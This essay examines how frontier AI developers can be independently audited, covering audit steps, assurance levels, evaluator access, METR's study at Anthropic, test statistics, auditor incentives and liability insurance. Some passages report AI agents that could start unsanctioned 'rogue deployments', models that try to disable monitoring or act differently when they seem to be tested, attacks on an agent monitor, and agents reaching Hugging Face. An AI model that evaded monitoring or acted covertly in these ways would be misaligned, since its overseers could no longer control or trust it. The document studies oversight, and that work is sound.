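Even when a legislature sets a clear safety goal, somebody has to check whether developers meet it. An outside audit can show that a company did what it said it did and that a particular search for dangers found none, but it can't prove that a model is safe. How much it establishes depends on what the auditors could see, how long they had and how good their tests were.

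### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and that its staff completed every check in the company's safety framework before release. An audit of these two claims might go like this:

1. Scope. The auditor and the company agree in writing which claims, models and dates the audit covers. The auditor also records what result would count as a failure, so that nobody can move the line later.
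2. Access. The company provides accounts, documents and people to talk to. The most sensitive files may stay on company laptops or in a room on its premises.
3. Evidence. The auditor collects the release checklist and test records, then traces a sample of them back to the raw logs.
4. Tests. The auditor reruns some of the company's tests and adds new ones. Some of these switch off the safety filters, to see what the model could do if the filters failed.
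5. Interviews. The checklist may show that a biologist approved the results. The biologist may add that she had an hour to read forty pages.
6. Judgment. The auditor decides whether the evidence supports each claim, and how confidently.
7. Report. The company can correct factual errors but can't rewrite the conclusions. Its board gets the full version and the public usually gets a shorter one.
8. Follow-up. The auditor checks that the company has fixed the faults, and withdraws the conclusion if the model changes too much.

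Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people. He thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company.

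Companies have some good reasons to be cautious, because an auditor who holds their secrets becomes a target for attackers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In the other, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

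A cheaper kind of audit, like the one Illinois will require, mostly checks whether a company keeps its own promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission these reviews. The reviews give employees a reason to take the framework seriously, but they cost money and can expose confidential information.

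### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different amounts of evidence. Miles Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can trust a result. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing. His co-authors include staff of METR and other evaluators, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan.

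| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Concealment; gaps between documents and practice; abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; computation records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
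| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered chips or monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

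The costs are loose estimates. The levels differ most in how much the auditor takes on trust. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says about itself, and might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence of a dangerous hacking ability. An AAL-2 auditor can rerun the company's tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. Auditors at either level can catch mistakes, but they are unlikely to catch a company that is lying carefully. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could one day be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

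Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it catches glaring problems at a fairly low cost. For the most advanced developers, they recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal, because these companies have the newest and least understood models, which makes it riskier to rely on their own claims. One possible definition of this group is any company that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible with existing technology.

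This is a sensible plan for building up the field. But an AAL-2 audit still depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditor, so it offers limited protection against a developer that would, which is the kind a regulator should worry about most.

### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about a product and wrong about the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. It can happen in several ways:

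- The auditor tests the public chatbot, but the company's own engineers use a stronger model with fewer safeguards.
- The auditor tests a model on Monday, and on Friday the company connects it to a web browser.
- A model refuses to write a complete piece of malware, but writes every part of it when an agent program requests the parts separately.
- The company protects its public service well and its research servers badly. A thief takes the model's weights and runs the model with no safeguards at all.

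Auditors would examine computing hardware and management as well as models. If a company says that it uses 60,000 chips to serve customers, but customer traffic accounts for only 40,000, an auditor can ask what the other 20,000 are used for, since they might be part of an undisclosed training run.

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that audits should include models that only employees use. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that tests of the final version of a model could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which specializes in studying models that deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures. For example, a model that tries to disable its monitoring is much more dangerous at a company that monitors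 only half of its agents than at one that monitors all of them.

Broad audits require more subjective judgment than narrow ones. Two competent auditors will usually agree on whether a jailbreak works, but they may disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture, and a company that dislikes the finding can dispute it for months. A broad audit is also more work, so a legislature that asks for one should expect to pay for a bigger team.

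### What evaluators were given

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few got early or deeper access, but even those with early access often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI among the first AAL-1 audits.

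Evaluators got considerably more access in 2026. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a month-long exercise with all of these companies except Amazon. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR studied whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

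The companies could not veto that report, but any of them could have left the pilot without METR disclosing it, until the company approved the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after a bad result, readers would not know. METR also admits that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

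Outside reviewers' access still varies between engagements. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to block publication, but it didn't do so or redact anything.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both backed embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started work on those terms. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI interpretability company Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of employee-level access.

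Access also has to lead to a definite finding. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator tries to verify or disprove a developer's safety claim. If a developer claimed to monitor every agent on its network, an evaluator could start a harmless agent without warning and see whether anybody noticed.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best recent example of what deep access can produce. METR asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from using AI to do the research. California's SB 27 is meant to slow that kind of speedup.

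METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of two and a half full-time employees, or roughly half a year's work for one person. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

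METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Its main statistical estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Every estimate is above 1, but the lowest implies almost no acceleration, so there is better evidence that progress sped up than there is for how much.

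METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own.

The evaluators also checked the company's own account. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and found that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. Testing a public chatbot could not have revealed that understatement. METR had also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it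 found that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey about model use (METR, 2026).

The study's biggest weakness is that readers can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company can't redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions will nonetheless be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

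Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Brundage and colleagues include computation records in AAL-2. The study resembled an AAL-2 audit in its length and most of its access, but it answered one question about the company and left out these important records.

An exercise at OpenAI shows why auditors need to check whether the flaws they find get fixed. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's word for it.

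### What tests of a model can miss

Even when an auditor has complete access to a model, the test results depend on the auditor's tools and budget. Suppose a model solves each exercise in a hacking test on 10 percent of its attempts. An auditor who can afford one attempt per exercise will report a success rate of about 10 percent. A criminal who can afford 20 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, will succeed about 88 percent of the time if the attempts are independent. Better software around the model, such as a program that lets it run code and correct its errors, can raise the figure further. An auditor with a small budget may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

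Tests can also overstate or understate what a model can do in real use. A hacking exercise may overstate it by being easier than a real attack, with a tidy target and no defenders. The exercise may understate it by being shorter and simpler than the work a determined attacker would set the model, so that some of the model's abilities go untested. METR's finding at Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far it applies to messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is.

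Audit results also go out of date. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release about five new models between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with a yearly review of management, a review after each release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that change daily. A certificate would name the version it covers and lapse after a material change, but there is no agreement yet on what counts as material. If every adjustment to a filter counted, no company would keep a certificate for long.

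Finally, a model may behave differently when something suggests it is being tested. In August 2026 the evaluator Transluce reported that models changed their answers according to who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI laboratories. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones don't. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior in ordinary use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling can't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors could both test models and sample their ordinary use, but Steinhardt says researchers don't yet know how to solve the problem of models behaving differently when tested.

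### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of 1,000 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a result this good would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent.

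A failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean about 3,000 failures over a million similar requests. The real number could be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 3,000. To bound the rate at three failures in a million, the auditor would need about a million tests with no failures.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use, that the auditor recognizes every failure, and that the model stays the same. In practice all of these can break:

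- If the 1,000 requests are rewordings of 20 basic ones, the auditor may have little more information than 20 tests would give. The upper bound for 20 clean tests is about 14 percent.
- Attackers don't choose requests at random. Somebody who finds one that works can repeat it and share it, so failures could far exceed 3,000.
- If the auditor's scoring catches only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to about 0.6 percent.
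- If the company changes the model or its filters next week, the bound describes a system that nobody is using any more.

To assess the risk of a rare catastrophe, an auditor needs to know why a model is safe, as well as how it behaves in tests. Good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge needed to make a virus is more reassuring than a thousand refusals from a model that has it. A safety case should explain why the model is safe, and auditors can test each of its assumptions.

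### The supply of auditors and the cost

There appears to be no reliable count of people qualified to audit a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues describe technical experts as few and note that many hold shares in the companies that need auditing. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. An audit team cannot audit a company's training of its models if none of its members understand how that training works.

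METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many people an audit mandate would need. Studying one large question at one company took about half a person-year. If a full audit covered ten questions of that size, it would take about five person-years, and annual audits of ten developers would need around 50 full-time auditors. That is tiny by the standards of the big accounting firms, but many of the people who could do the hardest parts already work for developers, and government testers want to hire them too.

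Money is less of an obstacle. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost no more than the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. An AAL-3 audit at $5 million a year would cost the smallest developer that the act counts as large 1 percent of its revenue. Cost is a bigger problem for start-ups with little revenue and for nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which can't rely on donations to audit the whole industry every year.

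Supporters of mandatory audits reply that the law would create a supply of auditors. Accounting firms have little reason to train frontier AI auditors while audits are optional, but a legal deadline gives them customers to plan for. Financial auditing grew similarly after Congress required audited accounts from listed companies in the 1930s.

The reply is convincing about the number of auditors but less so about their quality. A mandate guarantees demand for a signed report, and a firm can produce one by sending generalists with a checklist. Brundage and colleagues would guard against this with accreditation and teams that combine a large firm with smaller specialists. Anthropic has already engaged both kinds of evaluator: the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

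The shortage is also worse for some kinds of audit than for others. Many experienced auditors could learn to check whether a company followed its own procedures, but few people can tell whether a new model has a hidden dangerous ability. A legislature could require compliance reviews first and add independent tests of models as more specialists become available. Illinois has required compliance reviews but has set no date for independent tests.

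## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with the skill and access to find a serious fault may still have a reason to understate it. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Under most American laws and bills so far, the developer would hire its own auditor.

### When softening a report pays

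Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's safeguards are weak and is deciding whether to write "weak" or "room for improvement". A small illustrative model shows what a purely self-interested auditor would consider. Softening the report pays when

*d* × *V* > *p* × *L*

- *d* is the added chance of losing the client after a harsh report.
- *V* is the value of future work from that client.
- *p* is the chance that somebody catches the auditor softening the report.
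- *L* is what the auditor would then lose, in fines, damages and other clients.

Suppose *d* is 0.5, *V* is $5 million, *p* is 0.1 and *L* is $10 million. A harsh report costs the auditor $2.5 million in expected future work, while a soft one carries an expected penalty of $1 million, so the auditor is better off softening the report. These numbers are invented, but they show how far each kind of reform would have to go on its own.

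| Reform | What it changes | When honesty starts to pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random assignment, so the client can't drop a strict auditor | Lowers *d* | Below 0.2 |
| Repeat checks by a second team | Raise *p* | Above 0.25 |
| Liability for misleading reports | Raises *L* | Above $25 million |

Repeating one audit in five would not be enough by itself, even if the second team caught every soft report, but it would be if the legislature also halved the chance that an auditor loses the client over a harsh report.

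Frontier AI makes the problem worse in two ways. There are very few clients, so each one is worth a lot to an auditor. And because disasters are rare, an auditor who plays down the danger will probably never be found out.

*V* can be something other than money. An unpaid evaluator such as METR still needs developers to keep giving it access, and an evaluator may also hope for a job at the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how to design AI audits, cites evidence that financial auditors do worse work for clients who might buy other services from them later. It also describes a milder form of influence, in which the auditors of Pymetrics, a company that makes hiring software, let the company help frame the questions they would ask.

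Most auditors are probably more honest than this model assumes. But if developers keep rehiring lenient auditors and dropping strict ones, the lenient ones will end up with most of the work, even if nobody deliberately softens a report.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

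Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends the regulator a report. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

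The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
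4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. The auditors' particulate readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant would pass without its readings looking suspiciously low. Nearly three-quarters of them were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings.

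The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, though some false reporting continued. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so more honest firms signing up could not alone explain the change. Average pollution at the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants improved the most.

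The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten during the year before the experiment. More truthful audits would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had never acted on them.

### Whether a license is enough

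Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in an AI Frontiers essay that private AI verifiers would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created complex securities paid the agencies to rate them, and could choose whichever agency gave the most generous ratings. Weil expects developers to shop for verifiers in the same way.

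*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the think tank CSIS, replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas IVOs would need a public license and could lose it. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, paid for the report.

Auditors in Gujarat lied even though they could lose their public licenses for it. A license deters lying only if the licensing body finds out what the auditor left out, which in Gujarat required someone to measure the same chimney again with the same instruments. A state that licenses AI verifiers should therefore budget for repeat checks as well as for reading applications.

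### From 473 factories to a handful of developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and frontier AI differs from textile manufacturing in ways that matter.

Random assignment is probably the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If there are five frontier developers and three auditors, each auditor will meet every developer again within a few years, and so has reason to avoid upsetting any of them. A developer that can't dismiss its auditor can still refuse to hire the auditor's staff, or complain to the agency that makes the assignments.

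Repeating an AI audit to check its results would be useful, but it can take much longer than repeating a pollution test, which needs a day and a laboratory. A second AI team could rerun selected tests on a stored copy of the model, but repeating all of METR's study at Anthropic would take someone another half a year. There is also no instrument that measures whether a safety framework is adequate.

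Planting a fault to test an auditor may be cheaper than repeating the audit. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An AI agency could arrange for a few of a developer's internal agents to run unmonitored for a week, in a sealed environment, without telling the auditor. If the auditor misses three out of four planted faults, the agency can send someone else next time without needing to know whether the auditor was careless or lenient. The staff who deal with the auditor mustn't know about the test either, which could be hard to ensure in a small company.

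Paying auditors from a central fund is the existing model best suited to frontier AI, because it works with any number of companies. Ten audits a year at $1 million each would need an annual industry levy of $10 million, which is small compared with what frontier developers spend on computing.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained about him and Andersen took him off the account.

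Andersen as a whole risked far more than it gained by keeping Enron happy. Enron supplied roughly 0.6 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm soon gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

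The partners who ran the Enron account faced a different bet, because their careers depended on one client. So the relevant *V* and *L* may be those of the person who signs the report. A large fine on an AI audit firm might have little effect if its lead evaluator earns a bonus for renewing the contract.

Enron shows that a famous name and the risk of ruin aren't enough to keep an auditor strict. It doesn't prove that fees caused the bad audits, because Enron's executives also hid information from Andersen, and an auditor with nothing to gain might have missed some of the fraud. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence about cause because it compared similar plants under different rules.

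Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register, inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. Inspections raise the chance of catching a lenient audit. The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, so they have less to gain from pleasing a client. It required independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor.

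Public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favor of making companies change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2023, more than twenty years after Enron, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Without the board, though, nobody outside the audit firms would have known about these failures.

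### Boeing's 737 MAX

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues for licensed verifiers partly by comparing AI with aviation. If Boeing found a structural problem in a new aircraft, they write, it would not decide alone whether the plane could fly. That is true in law, but the history of the 737 MAX suggests that outside approval is a weaker safeguard in practice.

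The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, and when the 737 MAX was being certified, it also appointed them. The 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

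A congressional investigation later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39 percent said they perceived undue pressure. They had more to lose than an outside auditor who risks losing a client, because they could lose their salary, pension and colleagues all at once.

The 737 MAX is therefore only indirect evidence about outside auditors, since the nearest equivalent in AI is a developer's own safety team. It also doesn't prove that delegation always fails, because the FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became very safe. Concealment was also part of the problem. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

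The case shows that a regulator's power to refuse approval is of little use if the regulator doesn't know what to refuse. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who do the delegated work, and created penalties for interfering with them. An evaluator embedded in an AI developer would need similar protection, and a way to report to the regulator without going through the developer's managers.

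### Making an insurer the judge

Weil would give the job of verification to somebody who loses money when the verdict is wrong. His proposal, which the Institute for Law & AI has republished, is compulsory liability insurance:

1. The law requires every frontier developer to carry insurance up to a set amount.
2. An insurer assesses the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and sets a premium.
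3. The insurer monitors the developer and can make cover depend on particular precautions. A big change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights, leads to a fresh assessment.
4. If the developer is liable for harm, the insurer pays, up to the limit of the policy.

The developer still chooses its insurer and will prefer a cheap one. But an insurer that charges a dangerous developer too little bears the loss, and nobody has to prove that it was lenient. Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, which requires much less knowledge of AI than judging whether a model is safe.

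Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted to know which electrical equipment would burn down the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, which looks like the conflict of interest he objects to in AI. He thinks this arrangement works for household goods because a toaster's buyer is usually the person it might burn, so buyers want an honest test. But AI can harm parties who aren't the developer's customers, such as a hospital hacked by somebody else's AI agent.

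The proposal depends on developers being liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the state's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability. If victims can't sue, the insurer has nothing to pay, and even a very dangerous developer could buy cover for almost nothing. Compulsory insurance therefore fits badly with Ball's plan to protect approved developers from lawsuits over misuse.

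### What a premium leaves out

Suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss that its policy covers. The fair premium, before the insurer's costs and profit, is $10 million a year. If better containment would halve the chance, the premium should fall by $5 million, so containment that costs $3 million a year is a good investment.

Now suppose the disaster would cost $500 billion, with the same 0.1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but an insurer whose policy stops at $10 billion still expects to pay only $10 million, so the premium reflects 2 percent of the expected damage. Halving the chance of disaster would be worth $250 million a year to the public and $5 million to the insurer. A precaution that reduced the damage from $500 billion to $50 billion would be worth nothing to the insurer, which would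 pay $10 billion either way.

Weil accepts this limit. He would use insurance for what he calls the "insurable layer" of harm and keep public oversight for the rest. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss.

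He also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses mostly prevent catastrophes as well. This seems right for containment and security, since the weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face could also let a more dangerous model escape. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because a filter that blocks questions about pathogens probably prevents very few ordinary claims. An insurer worried about its payouts would have little reason to test that filter carefully.

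Catastrophe bonds could add some capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains how investors would put money into a separate fund and the developer would pay them a regular return, much like a premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, the investors would lose some or all of their money. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a license. But the whole catastrophe bond market, which mostly covers storms and earthquakes, was worth less than $100 billion in 2025, so it could not cover a $500 billion disaster either.

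### The insurers' retreat

Insurers have been moving away from covering AI. More than 60 American insurance groups have applied to exclude AI from business policies, according to CSIS, and by April 2026 state officials had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion covers any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover just for being accused of using AI. Insurers that apply for an exclusion haven't necessarily withdrawn cover yet, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

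CSIS gives several reasons. Insurers can't see how their customers use AI. They also have no typical loss on which to base premiums, since claims and settlements have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars over an airline's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. And one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day, whereas insurance normally relies on only a few customers having a bad year at the same time.

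Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, so they are only indirect evidence about insuring developers. OpenAI's policy is more relevant, and reportedly covers up to $300 million of emerging AI risks. A legal requirement of $10 billion in cover would be about 33 times as much.

Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that companies that can't get AI cover will push for clearer safety standards, much as nervous cyber insurers helped spread multi-factor authentication. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whose view CSIS reports, expect fears about insuring AI to prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the scholars expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. Some specialist insurers have started covering AI, but their limits reach only $25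 million to $50 million per customer.

Weil answers that the market needs a law requiring developers to carry insurance. A developer gains little by insuring against damages so large that it could never pay them, so it won't buy enough cover voluntarily. He notes that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses. He thinks the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium.

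Making a developer stop because it can't afford the required insurance is reasonable when the premium is high because the developer is dangerous. It isn't reasonable when no insurer will sell the required cover to anyone, since careful developers would have to stop along with careless ones. A legislature could avoid this by initially requiring only as much cover as insurers can provide. CSIS describes an industry proposal with about $500 million of private cover, then an industry-funded pool of tens of billions of dollars, and finally government money above both.

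### Whether insurers would make developers safer

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would do the job well even if they could afford it. Their evidence is cyber insurance, where insurers had a similar chance to act as private regulators. Insurers mostly relied on questionnaires that missed important details. They set premiums largely by a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Many avoided more thorough assessments for fear of losing customers to less demanding rivals.

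Insurers have the same conflict of interest as auditors, because an insurer that inspects too closely can lose a client. Cyber insurers did eventually lose money by misjudging risk when ransomware surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many premiums. But raising everybody's premium after the losses arrive does not reward the customers who take more care.

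Schwarcz and Wolff also found that the lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case the victims sued. An insurer pays for successful claims, so hiding evidence of carelessness can save it as much money as preventing the harm.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) makes the case for insurers. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, although he finished the research before he joined. He points out that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic protections. Even a crude premium rises with the scale of a company's activity, which makes reckless growth more expensive.

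His best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report gave a figure of one per 20,000 years. The insurers were much closer to the truth, despite having very little data. This is encouraging, but reactor designs changed slowly and insurers could inspect each plant for years, whereas a frontier AI developer may replace its best model several times during one annual policy.

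Trout thinks large developers may respond to a law requiring insurance by creating captives, which are insurance companies they own. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive would satisfy a badly written law while leaving the developer to judge its own safety with its own money, so the law would have to limit captives.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier developers, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own together. The mutual would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool safety research. Each developer would have a reason to want strict inspections of its rivals, because it would help to pay for their accidents. But in a mutual with only five members, the developers might also agree to be lenient with one another.

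For accidents costing up to a few billion dollars, compulsory insurance looks like a useful addition to audits. But for the disasters that frontier AI laws are mainly about, the insurer would have nearly as little to lose as a paid auditor.

### How current laws and bills choose verifiers

California's AB 1, which would have the state assign evaluators, is the exception among the main American measures.

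| Measure | Who chooses the verifier | Main protection against leniency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | General auditing standards; no license |
| Connecticut pilot | The developer, from up to five approved IVOs | IVO staff may not own shares in, or work for, companies they verify |
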